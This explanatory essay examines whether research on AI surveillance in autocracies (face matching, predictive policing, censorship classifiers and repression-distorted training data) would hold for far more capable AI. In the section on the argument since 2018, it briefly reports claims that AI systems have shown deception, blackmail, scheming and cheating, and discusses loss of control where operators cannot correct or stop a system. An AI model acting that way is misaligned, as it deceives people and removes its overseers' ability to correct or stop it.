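# Do the lessons of today's AI surveillance hold for far more capable AI in autocracies?

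## What would it mean for today's findings to hold for far more capable AI?

AI surveillance is the use of machine learning, software that learns patterns from examples, to watch a population. It has three main uses today. Face recognition identifies people in camera images. Predictive policing gives people or places a risk score, which helps officers decide whom to question. Text systems scan posts and messages so that censors can delete them or officials can follow public discussion. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on how AI supports authoritarian practices, argues that AI's novelty lies in reducing the money and labour needed to watch everyone, since states spied on their subjects long before computers.

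Research on AI surveillance in autocracies suggests that it serves its owners less well than one might think. The software makes errors because its data are censored, false alarms overwhelm the police, and people still have to check what it flags. But these findings describe particular systems at a particular time, and some may not hold for AI that reads and reasons as well as an intelligence analyst, runs a security agency with little supervision, or no longer does what its owner wants.

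### Fear and information

The more a ruler represses, the less he can learn about what his subjects and officials think. This basic problem is older than computers, and Wintrobe (1998) named it in *The Dictator's Dilemma*. Any office has a mild version of it. A manager who sacks whoever brings bad news soon hears only good news, and cannot tell from it whether the business is sound. Wintrobe's own example is the emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he did. His power got him applause but not an honest opinion of his playing. Greek cities sent him every prize they had for it, their delegates begged him to sing after dinner, and he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music.

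Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, looked at the same problem from the subject's side. A person has a private preference, the position he would take in a secret ballot, and a public preference, the one he lets others see. Preference falsification means publicly stating an opinion one does not hold because stating the true one would be dangerous or put one at a disadvantage. A student who argues for the professor's politics in an essay to get a better mark is falsifying his preferences, while one who avoids politics altogether is self-censoring. The difference matters to anyone collecting data, because self-censorship leaves gaps that a careful reader may notice, while preference falsification adds false entries that look just like true ones.

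Kuran turned this into a small model. If x is what a person privately wants and y is what he says in public, his satisfaction is

V(y) = R(y) + N(y | x),

where R is what he gains or loses by having a reputation for y, and N is what he gains from honesty, which shrinks as y moves away from x. R depends on how many other people appear to hold y. So while the opposition looks small, people who detest the government go on praising it. Then some minor event makes the opposition look slightly larger. A few people switch sides, their switching makes it look larger still, and support that seemed solid is gone within weeks.

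His main case is Iran. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, a CIA study described the country as an island of stability. The Soviet government backed the Shah until the last few weeks. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would manage to put down the uprising, and as late as that December his lieutenants were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired. If even Khomeini did not know, the intelligence services lacked more than a list of secret opponents. Each Iranian's choice depended on what he expected other Iranians to do, so a complete file of private opinions would still not have shown when the revolution would happen.

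One might conclude that repression defeats itself. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, show that this does not follow. In their model a popular ruler always receives public signs of support, and an unpopular one receives them with probability q, which rises with repression. Let p be the chance that the ruler is popular before anyone has seen a sign. After a show of support, he and his opponents alike should put that chance at

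p / (p + (1 − p)q).

Suppose p is 0.4. In a mild regime, where q is 0.1, a cheering crowd raises the figure to 0.87. In a harsh one, where q is 0.9, it raises it only to 0.43, so the cheering is little evidence of support. But the harsh ruler already employs secret police and can mobilise them easily. He does so whether or not a threat exists, which wastes some effort but keeps him in power. The moderately repressive ruler is in real danger because he finds it hard to mobilise his police and gambles that the cheering is sincere. Gehlbach and colleagues count the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceauşescu among those who gambled this way and lost. In late 1989 he addressed a crowd that his own officials had assembled. The crowd jeered him, and he was dead within four days.

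In the model, a harsh enough ruler can stay in power even when badly informed, so evidence that AI software leaves a ruler badly informed does not by itself show that it leaves him insecure. The baseline model also assumes that the ruler and his opponents observe the same crowd. Surveillance that worked would give the ruler information his opponents lack, which could substantially change the balance between them.

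### How capable is "far more capable"?

Transformative AI means AI that matches or exceeds human experts at most intellectual work, including intelligence analysis, and can act on its own for long periods. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, sets a higher bar for a similar concept he calls "powerful AI". It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and run as millions of copies that think perhaps ten to a hundred times faster than people. For surveillance, the number of copies may matter more than how smart each one is, because a secret police with a million merely competent readers would already be something new.

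In January 2026 Amodei wrote that some of the strongest engineers he knew were handing almost all their coding to AI, and that powerful AI might be one or two years away, or considerably further. He has a commercial interest in AI, but intelligence services are also making plans for it. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed that the agency had used AI to produce an intelligence report with no human involvement, apparently for the first time. He expected "AI co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* adds that the agency had tried out 300 AI projects in a year, including translation, and that Ellis wanted humans to keep making the important decisions. The AI-written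 report shows that software can carry out every step of producing one, but not that the result was any good.

It also matters which part of the job the software did. In *AI and expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name for the CIA's study centre, splits intelligence into sensing and sense-making. Sensing is gathering material, such as by recruiting a source, photographing a missile site or intercepting a call, and sense-making is working out what the material means. An AI that equals a human analyst has caught up in sense-making. Much of the argument about AI and autocracy depends on whether it would also have more, and more accurate, material to work on.

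"Far more capable" also covers three changes that can happen separately. AI may come to read as well as an analyst, catching irony, dialect and allusion and weighing one report against another. It may come to run security work unsupervised, choosing whom to watch and whom to punish. Or it may stop obeying the ruler. A government can use AI that reads very well and still leave every decision to people, which is roughly the CIA's stated plan. A reckless government can also hand decisions to software that reads badly. Disobedience is far more dangerous to the ruler if the AI commands the police than if it only writes summaries.

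The three changes also threaten different findings. Better reading threatens those about errors of understanding. Unsupervised operation threatens those about the ruler's need for reviewers, informers and policemen. Amodei thinks this need has so far protected people, because autocrats require humans to carry out their orders and there are limits to how inhumane most humans are willing to be. Disobedient AI would bring back the ruler's old problem of subordinates he cannot trust, in a form nobody has handled before.

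### The argument since 2018

*Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, by the historian Harari (2018), is the best-known version of the claim that AI favours dictators. He treats democracy and dictatorship as two systems for processing data. Democracies spread information and decisions across many people and institutions, while dictatorships concentrate both in one place. With twentieth-century technology, no central office could process everything fast enough, which he thinks is one reason the Soviet economy lagged behind the American one. In his view, machine learning removes that bottleneck. It may even turn concentration from a handicap of authoritarian regimes into their "decisive advantage", because a model learns more from one database on a billion people than from partial records on a million.

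Harari's assumption that dictators had the facts but could not process them is doubtful. They may have lacked a way to check whether their information was true. Harari's own example, Google's AlphaZero, had such a check. The program taught itself chess in four hours without studying any human games, then won 28 games and drew 72 against a program that had been a world computer champion. It could learn without human examples because every practice game ended in a win, a loss or a draw under the rules of chess. A security ministry has no comparable way to find out whether a citizen who praises the president means it.

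Political scientists have targeted this weak point. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, repeats an objection he made the year before with Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, that officials will falsify the numbers if their careers depend on them. He concedes that their article made plausible claims with little proof, and he finds firmer support in an experiment by Eddie Yang on Chinese social media posts.

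Meanwhile, the worry returned in a stronger form among people who expect transformative AI. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, considers whether a totalitarian regime could last for millennia. Such regimes have so far fallen to foreign enemies, resistance at home, or disputes over succession. AI could in principle remove all three threats. A large enough technical lead could let the regime defeat its enemies, surveillance could find resistance early, and a machine with fixed instructions could go on ruling after the leader's death. 80,000 Hours puts the chance below one per cent, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation, but takes the risk seriously because there might be no way back. Amodei is more alarmed, and thinks an AI might even list dissenters who never voiced their dissent.

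Both of these fears depend on AI doing what its owner wants. Harari made this assumption openly; he thought we should fear AI because it would probably always obey. That premise looks weaker now. Amodei reports that AI systems have shown behaviours including deception, blackmail, scheming and cheating, and says there is ample evidence that they are hard to control. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI should make autocracies less secure in the long run, because their security apparatus works on people who can feel fear, and no interrogator can frighten a program into confessing or complying. But an owner can retrain a disobedient program or switch it off, so this conclusion holds only under loss of control, where the system acts against the wishes of those who run it and they cannot reliably correct or stop it.

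In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Truex put Amodei's fear to Margaret Roberts and Jennifer Pan, who both study Chinese censorship. Pan doubted that any technology inherently favours governments or citizens. Social media, for example, looked like a tool of liberation during the Arab Spring, but democracy did not follow. She added that AI also produces a flood of new text, so sorting through it all may get no easier. Roberts granted that machines might free a ruler from relying on human agents with their own aims, but she expected people to notice how the system works and change their behaviour.

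The two camps contradict each other less than they seem to. Yang's experiment and the record of Chinese censorship concern existing AI, while the fear of permanent dictatorship rests on arguments about AI that does not exist yet. A failure in today's AI is evidence that far more capable AI would also fail only if the cause of the failure would still be present.

### Where a limit comes from

At least five causes can produce a limit of the kind that researchers now report.

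(a) The model is weak and misinterprets its input. Harari recounts that in October 2017 a Palestinian labourer posted a picture of himself beside a bulldozer, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's algorithm translated the caption, which any Arabic speaker would have understood, as "hurt them", and Israeli forces arrested him.

(b) Information missing from the data. People kept quiet or lied, or nobody recorded the thing that mattered.

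(c) People adapting. They learn what the system looks for and do something else. Truex mentions face masks and make-up as defences against cameras.

(d) Officials' incentives. Those who feed the system, or answer for its results, gain by making the results look good.

**(e) The political consequences of errors.** An imperfect system must trade missed threats against false alarms, and politics determines how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid a missed threat. Pan told Truex that she had asked DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, about tickets for a section of the Great Wall. The answer touched on Mao Zedong, and the whole conversation disappeared. Missing information about the Wall wasn't the cause. Chinese companies answer to the government for what their chatbots produce, and presumably a wrong sentence about Mao is worse for them than failing to help many tourists.

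Almost by definition, limits that come from weak models must fade as models improve. Other limits may fade too, but anyone who claims they will has to explain how. Perhaps AI will gather information that used to be missing, learn to spot new evasions faster than people invent them, replace officials, or make so few mistakes that their consequences stop mattering. These are separate claims, and a higher score on a reasoning test would not establish any of them. A finding can also have several causes. False alarms may come partly from bad software and partly from a ruler who would rather arrest a hundred innocent people than miss one plotter, in which case better software would remove only some of the false alarms.

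A rough way to tell the causes apart is to ask whether a first-rate human analyst, given the same files as the model and unlimited time, would have made the same mistake. If she would have avoided it, the model was weak, but if she would have made it too, an AI that merely equals her will keep making it.

Limits of the first sort have rarely lasted. Early image generators drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, although the information they needed was in almost any photograph of a hand. Many users thought this flaw was inherent in the technology. Amodei notes that developers fix nearly every such weakness quickly, often within months, and that in the three years to January 2026 AI went from struggling with primary-school arithmetic to making progress on unsolved mathematical problems. The bulldozer arrest was the same type of failure.

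A more capable model may still fail to predict what people will say once they stop being afraid. Relaying an argument of Yang's, Roberts told Truex in 2026 that this was still a problem because people censor themselves, which leaves the model with no examples of the speech that a crisis would release. According to Farrell's account of Yang's results, more of the same data hardly helps. The CIA also misjudged Iran in 1977 despite having enough competent analysts.

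The comparison with a human analyst has a weakness, though, because it assumes that the AI would have only the same files. No agency in 1977 could have had people read every letter and listen to every telephone call in Iran, but a million machine analysts might be able to. Some of the information counted as missing may have been in files nobody read, or in letters and calls nobody monitored.

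## How well does AI surveillance work today?

How well AI surveillance works depends on whether it is meant to identify people, predict what they will do, or deter them. A system can be good at one of these and useless at another. Identification means matching a face to the right name. Prediction, such as picking out next week's protester from a million people who have done nothing yet, is much harder. Even a camera connected to nothing may deter people who think the police are watching.

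Most of the measurements come from democracies, because autocracies do not publish error rates for their police software. This is a serious handicap in assessing prediction, but less of one for face recognition, because Chinese companies submit their software to the same American tests as other companies.

### Matching faces

One-to-one matching compares two pictures to decide whether they show the same person, as when a passport gate checks a traveller's face against her passport photograph. One-to-many matching compares one picture with every picture on a list. Police need this when they have a picture of someone but don't know the person's name.

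In either case the software turns each face into a long row of numbers, and two pictures of the same person should produce similar rows. The software scores how similar the two rows are and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. The system's owner sets that threshold to implement a policy, according to slides by Patrick Grother of NIST, the American standards agency that runs the tests. A higher threshold gives fewer false matches but misses more people, and a lower one does the opposite.

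Grother illustrates the improvement in face recognition with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2014 algorithm gave them a similarity score that nearly half of all pairs of strangers would equal or exceed. A 2024 algorithm gave them a score that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would reach.

In NIST's one-to-one tests, the usual threshold wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that in March 2026 a newcomer performed slightly better than the median of more than 350 algorithms. On border photographs, it failed to match about 1.1 per cent of the pairs that showed the same person. The Chinese company Cloudwalk was among the leaders. Searching a list, or one-to-many matching, is harder, but ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State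 of the Art* (2024) reports that the Japanese company NEC missed only 0.15 per cent of the people it should have found, and China's SenseTime also did very well. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, announced top results in the latest one-to-many round.

The longer a watchlist is, the more likely a stranger is to resemble someone on it. As long as false matches are rare, a list ten times as long produces about ten times as many. It also matters how many of the people the camera sees are on the list. NIST contrasts an airport gate, where every traveller is expected to be in the database, with a casino trying to keep out compulsive gamblers, where almost nobody is expected to be on the list. A police camera in a shopping street is like the casino's, so nearly everyone who walks past is a possible false alarm.

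### From the laboratory to the street

The most useful street tests come from Essex, a county east of London, where two studies of the same software produced very different results. The software, Corsight's Apollo 4, compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alerts officers to possible matches. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) found that it recognised people on the list 89 per cent of the time. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that University of Cambridge researchers, using the same threshold, got 50.7 per cent.

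The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, ran the software on video from London in 2022. The 401 volunteers were actors, extras and police cadets who mixed with the crowd at real police deployments and walked past the cameras ten times each. The organisers asked them to walk normally but not to look down at their phones. Every filming day was bright and sunny, and the watchlist pictures were new police-style portraits with even lighting. In the Cambridge test, 188 actors walked past working police vans in Chelmsford, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*.

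Both studies sent actors past cameras in real streets, so differences between laboratory and street conditions cannot explain the whole gap. Location and weather probably account for some of it. In the laboratory's own footage, the recognition rate ranged from 84 per cent on one day in Oxford Street to 93 per cent on another at Piccadilly Circus. Camera angles and the way the actors walked may also have mattered, but it is hard to say how much.

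The gap between NIST's figures and either street result is easier to explain, because the pictures differ. A traveller at a passport gate stands still and looks at the camera, while the people in the London video were moving and some wore sunhats and sunglasses. NIST's 2019 *Face Recognition Vendor Test* tested frontal mugshots, profile views, webcam pictures and "wild" photographs separately because an algorithm's results depend heavily on the picture. Police searches of stored photographs are far more accurate than street cameras. Policing Insight reports that they are 99 per cent correct, again based on National Physical Laboratory data.

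Police also choose to miss some people in order to limit false alarms. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) recounts advice from Paul Taylor, the national police scientific adviser, on whether to lower the match threshold from 55 to 51. The force would have identified 1.7 per cent more people, but he thought this was not necessarily worth a 0.23 per cent rise in false alarms. A secret police force that does not mind stopping the wrong people could choose the lower threshold with the same software.

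Both studies found false alerts to be very rare. The laboratory estimated one for every 5,700 faces with a list of 18,000 pictures, and one for every 57,000 with a list of 1,800. These figures are less exact than they look, because the laboratory scaled them down from the rate in a test with a list of 180,000 pictures, where only three volunteers set off a false alert at this threshold.

A far more capable AI might not improve face matching much, since the software passed the human level some time ago. Policing Insight cites two standard tests in which people comparing two photographs made mistakes up to about a third of the time. The software's remaining misses in the street come largely from poor pictures and cautious thresholds, so more and better cameras might help more than better reasoning.

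### The people nobody counted

Police can make almost any system look excellent by counting its false alerts but not the people it misses. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* quotes Sussex Police calling their system "100 percent" accurate because all 61 of its alerts were correct. Essex, whose Corsight software missed half of the actors in Chelmsford, began using its cameras again in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports Corsight's claim of no false match in 353,000 faces.

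*MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) logs every deployment of live facial recognition by London's Metropolitan Police. Over two days of the August bank holiday weekend, the force ran cameras at four places in west London, using a watchlist of about 18,700 pictures. The cameras scanned an estimated 293,000 faces and produced 221 alerts, of which officers confirmed one as false. Officers made 129 arrests.

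The log doesn't record the wanted people who walked past unnoticed, because nobody knows who they were. If the system caught 89 per cent of the wanted people who passed, about 27 got away, but if it caught half, as in Chelmsford, more than 200 did. The log would look the same in both cases. London uses NEC's software, not Corsight's, so these numbers are only an illustration. To measure misses, someone has to send known people past the cameras, as the two Essex studies did.

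A facial recognition system can have a low rate of false alerts without finding anyone. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that London's Metropolitan Police had ten false alerts from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. The force's own *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) counts 962 arrests over the same period. In a later trial at some of London's busiest stations, railway police scanned over 330,000 faces and had one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Big Brother Watch campaigns against the technology, but the figures are the police's. Both forces had about one false alert per 300,000 faces.

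At least in London, most facial recognition alerts from street cameras are now correct. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reported that only eight of 42 matches in six early trials were correct. According to the South East Londoner, 87.5 per cent of alerts were false in 2020 and 0.56 per cent in 2025. Mistakes still harm people. Officers held one man for half an hour and demanded his fingerprints, although he had shown them several identity documents. Eight of the ten misidentified people in the BBC's count were black, which the police attributed to the very small sample.

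### Moscow's metro

In September 2017 Moscow had just over 3,000 cameras with live face recognition. By September 2020 all of its roughly 175,000 cameras had it, and by 2022 the city had more than 220,000 cameras. These figures come from the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), which shows how police can use such a network against a single protester.

On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin took the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. The figure held a banner saying so. Police monitoring the internet found pictures of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel. The pictures did not name him, but within two days the police knew who he was and where he lived. On 30 August they arrested him at a metro station and, by his account, told him that the cameras there had recognised him.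 A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about 283 euros, for not giving notice of a solo demonstration with a "quickly (de)assembled object".

This is a very clear success for face recognition, but Glukhin could not prove that the police had used it. Russian law did not require them to record its use. The Court accepted his claim because the police had identified him so quickly and the government neither offered another explanation nor explicitly denied it.

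The Court also mentions public reports of many similar cases, so Glukhin was not an isolated case. But these reports don't give a success rate, which would require knowing how many protesters the police looked for and failed to find, and how many strangers they stopped by mistake. Glukhin was also easy to find because he protested openly, appeared in clear photographs online and kept using the metro. When people conspire in a private flat, the police have no such images to match.

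### Predicting who will cause trouble

The police began looking for Glukhin only after he had done something. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, consider this timing crucial. They accept that AI can confirm who someone is when the state already has a suspect, but they consider it far less reliable at picking out, from millions of ordinary people, the few who might become a threat. They call this a difference of kind, not degree. A person's face changes little from one year to the next, but her electricity bill has no such stable connection to a riot next month.

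*Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (Sankin and Mattu, 2023), published by the news site The Markup, examined 23,631 predictions that the company Geolitica made for police in Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Each prediction named a place and a type of crime. The analysis included only predictions for places that officers did not then patrol, since a patrol might have prevented the crime. Fewer than 100 predictions, or under half a per cent, matched a crime that people later reported. For burglary, the rate was 0.1 per cent.

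A hit rate that low does not quite prove that the software was worthless, because burglaries are rare and a prediction that comes true once in a thousand times might still beat a sergeant's guess. Without that comparison, we cannot tell whether Geolitica's software had any predictive value. A captain in Plainfield told The Markup that his department had barely used the predictions, which may be stronger evidence that they were of little use. The data are from 2018, and comparable checks of newer systems are scarce.

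A security service would rather have a list of people than a list of places. In 2013 Chicago's police used an algorithm to list 426 people at high risk of involvement in gun violence. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared them with similar people who were not on the list. Those on the list were no more likely to be shot or killed, and of 405 murder victims in the city over about a year, three had been on it. But people on the list were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, probably because officers with a shooting to solve looked through it for suspects.

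Prediction is much harder to test than identification, because an arrest that a list caused looks the same in the records as one that the list predicted. A Russian police chief could hire 188 actors, as Cambridge did, to measure how many people his cameras miss, and keep the result secret, but he couldn't use actors to test whether a list predicts who will rebel.

### The platform in Xinjiang

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform is a police system in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live. It gathers information about residents and sends officers the names of people to investigate. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) is based on reverse-engineering the phone app officers used to access the platform. The app asked them to record everything from a person's height to the colour of their car. Other data came from checkpoints, cameras and phones. Reasons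 for suspicion included using too much electricity, avoiding the front door, having little to do with the neighbours, and using a phone registered to someone else.

As far as Human Rights Watch could tell from the app, the platform often relied on simple rules. One rule, for instance, was that officers should investigate anyone driving a car registered to someone else. Applying such a rule doesn't require machine learning, so the platform's failures are weak evidence about the limits of machine learning, and weaker evidence about the limits of far more capable AI.

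Leaked documents show what happened to people the platform flagged. In 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published a leaked internal bulletin, which said the platform had identified 24,412 suspicious people in southern Xinjiang during one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's name for its internment camps, and placed 706 in criminal detention. In 2020 Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in the region, whom the platform had flagged. It concluded that the great majority had done nothing unlawful. One woman was detained for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from her sister's foreign number.

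Officials sent 64 per cent of that week's suspects to the camps. This figure shows how often they acted on a flag, not how often the flag was right. Nobody had verified facts about which suspects were dangerous, and once a suspect was in a camp, nobody could find out what she would have done outside it. The platform seems to have been dreadful at finding terrorists. But if the government wanted grounds for locking up a large part of a population it distrusted, it may have been quite satisfied with the results.

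### Reading the public mood

Sentiment analysis software sorts texts by the attitude they express, such as approval or anger. Chinese agencies buy it as part of "public opinion monitoring". *China harvests masses of data on Western targets, documents show* (Cadell, Washington Post, 2021) draws on hundreds of tender documents, contracts and company filings. It describes a network of systems meant to give real-time warnings when online discussion threatens Beijing's interests.

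Software can easily count angry words, but people do not always mean what they write. *SemEval-2022 Task 6* (Abu Farha, Oprea, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition to detect sarcasm in texts whose writers had said whether they were being sarcastic. Their own labels are better evidence than a stranger's opinion, which most such tests rely on. On a score that combined missed sarcasm and false alarms, with 1 as a perfect result, the best entry reached about 0.61 in English and 0.56 in Arabic. Software of that time would therefore have mistaken many sarcastic comments about the government for praise. But this kind of failure comes from weak models, and results from 2022 are now old.

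Coded speech may be a more persistent problem, because people can change the code. Anastasopoulos and Lian recall the November 2022 protests against China's Covid rules, when crowds held up blank sheets of paper. A program that reads text can find nothing on a blank sheet. But once everyone knows what the paper means, police can search for photographs of people holding it.

### Does it keep people off the streets?

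A ruler might tolerate all these errors if surveillance prevented unrest, and some evidence suggests that it does. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues (2023) combined data on 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts. They found that local authorities bought more face recognition in the quarter after an episode of unrest.

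It is harder to establish whether the purchases reduced later unrest, because the places with the most unrest also buy the most cameras. To get around this problem, the economists used the weather, which police can't control. People protest more when the weather is good. Good weather brought noticeably more unrest where authorities had bought little face recognition, but the effect was weaker where they had bought more.

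The study's method is clever but limited. It counts protests using a database of news reports, so it misses any that no outlet covered, and a local government keen on surveillance may also be good at keeping protests out of the news. Contracts show what the police bought but not how they used it. A city that buys face recognition may also hire more officers, which could also reduce protests. Even if the cameras did prevent protests, the study cannot show whether they did so by identifying organisers or only by frightening everyone else.

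Xu (2021), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, studied an earlier wave of digital surveillance in Chinese counties. After counties adopted the systems, arrests of political activists and spending on public security rose, while the provision of public goods fell. Counties adopted the systems at different times, so Xu could compare changes in those that had them with changes in those that did not yet. He reasons that a ruler who cannot identify his opponents has to keep the whole population content, for instance with schools and clinics. Once the ruler can identify them, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

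This fits the view that surveillance helps a state find particular people. It does not show that the police arrested the right ones, since a county with a new system and a larger security budget might arrest more activists of every sort. The technology was much cruder than today's, but it still seems to have changed how officials governed, which is a reason to doubt that the technology's errors will limit its political effects.

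AI surveillance may control people partly through fear, even when it is inaccurate. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe any inmate at any moment. Inmates who never know when the guard is looking have to behave all the time. Similarly, a government that claims its AI sees everything can make people watch their words far beyond what it can actually monitor. Vendors contribute by overstating how reliable their products are.

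Anastasopoulos and Lian expect the bluff to fail once people see the machine make mistakes, and they cite research in which people trusted an algorithm less after watching it err. But those experiments tested whether people would rely on an algorithm's advice. Someone who learns that the police computer makes mistakes may fear it more, because she could be punished even if she obeys. Their own example could support either view. During a 2022 banking scandal in Henan, officials reportedly turned depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. This discredited the codes as a health measure, but people also learned that an official could confine them by changing a code. Some depositors protested anyway, and nobody knows how many stayed at home.

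Evidence on ordinary crime gives little support to the idea that cameras deter people just by being there. Big Brother Watch says the Cambridge study found no noticeable impact on crime during or after the deployments in Essex. But a van parked in a street for a few hours is a poor comparison with Moscow's permanent network, and protesters have different things to fear than burglars do.

Successful deterrence also leaves little to observe. Jennifer Pan told Truex that new technology already allows much more precise repression than in the past, and that the methods governments use to keep people from mobilising are becoming less visible. If she is right, outsiders will find it harder to tell a system that works from one that people only believe works. A government that benefits from the belief has a strong incentive to keep its error rates secret. A Muscovite deciding whether to carry a placard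 on the metro has no way to find out whether Moscow's cameras are as good as London's or miss half of the people the police are looking for.

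## Why does repression spoil the data that AI learns from?

Software that censors posts needs examples of what to censor. Under repression, people who fear punishment hide their most dangerous opinions or claim to hold safer ones, so the software has few examples of the posts its owner most wants to catch. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and Roberts (2023) named the damage that censorship, propaganda and fear do to the data AI learns from.

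### How a censor's software learns

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, such as posts to delete and posts to leave alone. To build one, a company gives it many posts that people have already sorted, called labelled examples. The program adjusts itself until its sorting mostly agrees with theirs. Nobody tells it why a post is forbidden. If the title of a banned book often appears in the "delete" pile, the program will treat that title as a warning sign, but it will miss a banned book that no post in the pile mentioned.

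Fear changes the data that AI learns from. Self-censorship keeps out examples of dissent, and preference falsification adds loyal posts from people who aren't loyal.

Self-censorship harms the censor's data more than deletion does. Other readers and foreign companies that collect text lose access to a deleted post, but the platform that deleted it can keep a copy and use it as a labelled example. The censor would have plenty to learn from if people kept writing forbidden posts, but it can't learn from posts that people were too afraid to write.

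These gaps are probably largest where an autocrat most needs the data. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), which compares authoritarian censorship with chatbots' refusals, argues that authoritarian governments suppress less than they could because some political information is useful to them, and that they have more reason to restrict communication that helps people act together. A classifier's training data might therefore include thousands of complaints about a corrupt mayor but hardly any calls to meet outside his office.

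On an ordinary day this makes little difference. Let s be the share of posts of a kind that fear had kept out of the training data, a the classifier's accuracy on familiar posts, and b its accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Its overall accuracy is

(1 − s)a + sb.

As an invented example, suppose accuracy is 95 per cent on familiar posts (a) and 40 per cent on unfamiliar ones (b). If one post in a thousand is unfamiliar, overall accuracy is 94.9 per cent, and nobody would notice the weakness. If a crisis raises the unfamiliar share to 30 per cent, overall accuracy falls to 78.5 per cent. A company could test its software every month and be satisfied with it, because the test posts would come from the same quiet months as the training posts.

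New subjects cause a similar problem even when people are not especially afraid. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) gives an example from a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, where a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants. Xi mentioned claims that people might live to 150, and discussion of "150 years old" rose sharply on Chinese platforms before officials suppressed it. A classifier that finished training in August would not have learned to treat the phrase as political. The censors then caught up, and one user of the messaging app WeChat found that his joke about immortality had vanished from his phone and had never reached his colleague. Such a gap in training lasts only until someone notices it, so the harm to the government depends on how much people can do before then.

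### Yang's experiment

Eddie Yang, now at Purdue University, tested the argument on Chinese data. By Farrell's account, Yang began with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, and used a Chinese social media company's model to score how politically sensitive they were. Farrell doesn't know how Yang got the model. Such systems are sold commercially, including one from a leading Chinese internet firm that *AI-tocracy* (Cao, Li and Yue, 2025) analyses. Using a company's own model let Yang come close to the methods of working censors.

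Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports that AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased, especially during political crises. In an earlier abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), Yang explains that people reveal their true preferences in a crisis. He also tried adding more data, the usual remedy for a weak model. According to Farrell, more domestic Chinese data improved accuracy only negligibly, but Chinese-language Twitter posts on similar subjects improved it significantly.

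Adding more domestic data barely improved the classifier, which is perhaps the most informative result. If one Weibo post in 100,000 openly called for a protest, ten times as many posts would contain about ten times as many such calls, which should have helped the classifier. The small gain suggests that posts useful for training were almost entirely absent, or that the extra insincere posts cancelled out the benefit of the few extra honest ones.

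Yang's abstracts and Farrell's post give the direction of these effects but not their size. Their descriptions would fit a fall in accuracy from 95 to 93 per cent as well as a fall from 95 to 60, though only the larger fall would worry a ruler much. What counted as a correct answer also matters. If the company's model had learned from the posts of frightened people, it might overlook some of what they would say if they dared. Anyone who used its scores as the standard would then underestimate how much censorship software misses.

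Yang's explanation of the crisis result may be too simple. By Kuran's reasoning, someone who expects the government to fall has a reason to exaggerate his opposition, just as he used to exaggerate his loyalty. Some of what people say in a crisis may therefore be false too. This hardly matters for censorship, because an insincere call to storm the ministry can draw as many people as a sincere one. The classifier fails because the post is unfamiliar, whether or not its author means it.

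### Can a censor borrow data from abroad?

Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, appears to contradict Yang about foreign data. Yang writes that the existence of the free world can help AI to censor. Law writes that academic studies simulating the use of foreign data found that it does not offset the constraint of politically biased data.

Both may be right. Suppose repression lowers a classifier's accuracy from 95 to 75 per cent, and adding posts from Twitter raises it to 82. The foreign posts have helped, but they have recovered only 7 of the 20 points lost. Yang's experiment is the better evidence on whether foreign data helps at all, and Farrell reports a significant gain, but neither claims that foreign data repairs all the damage.

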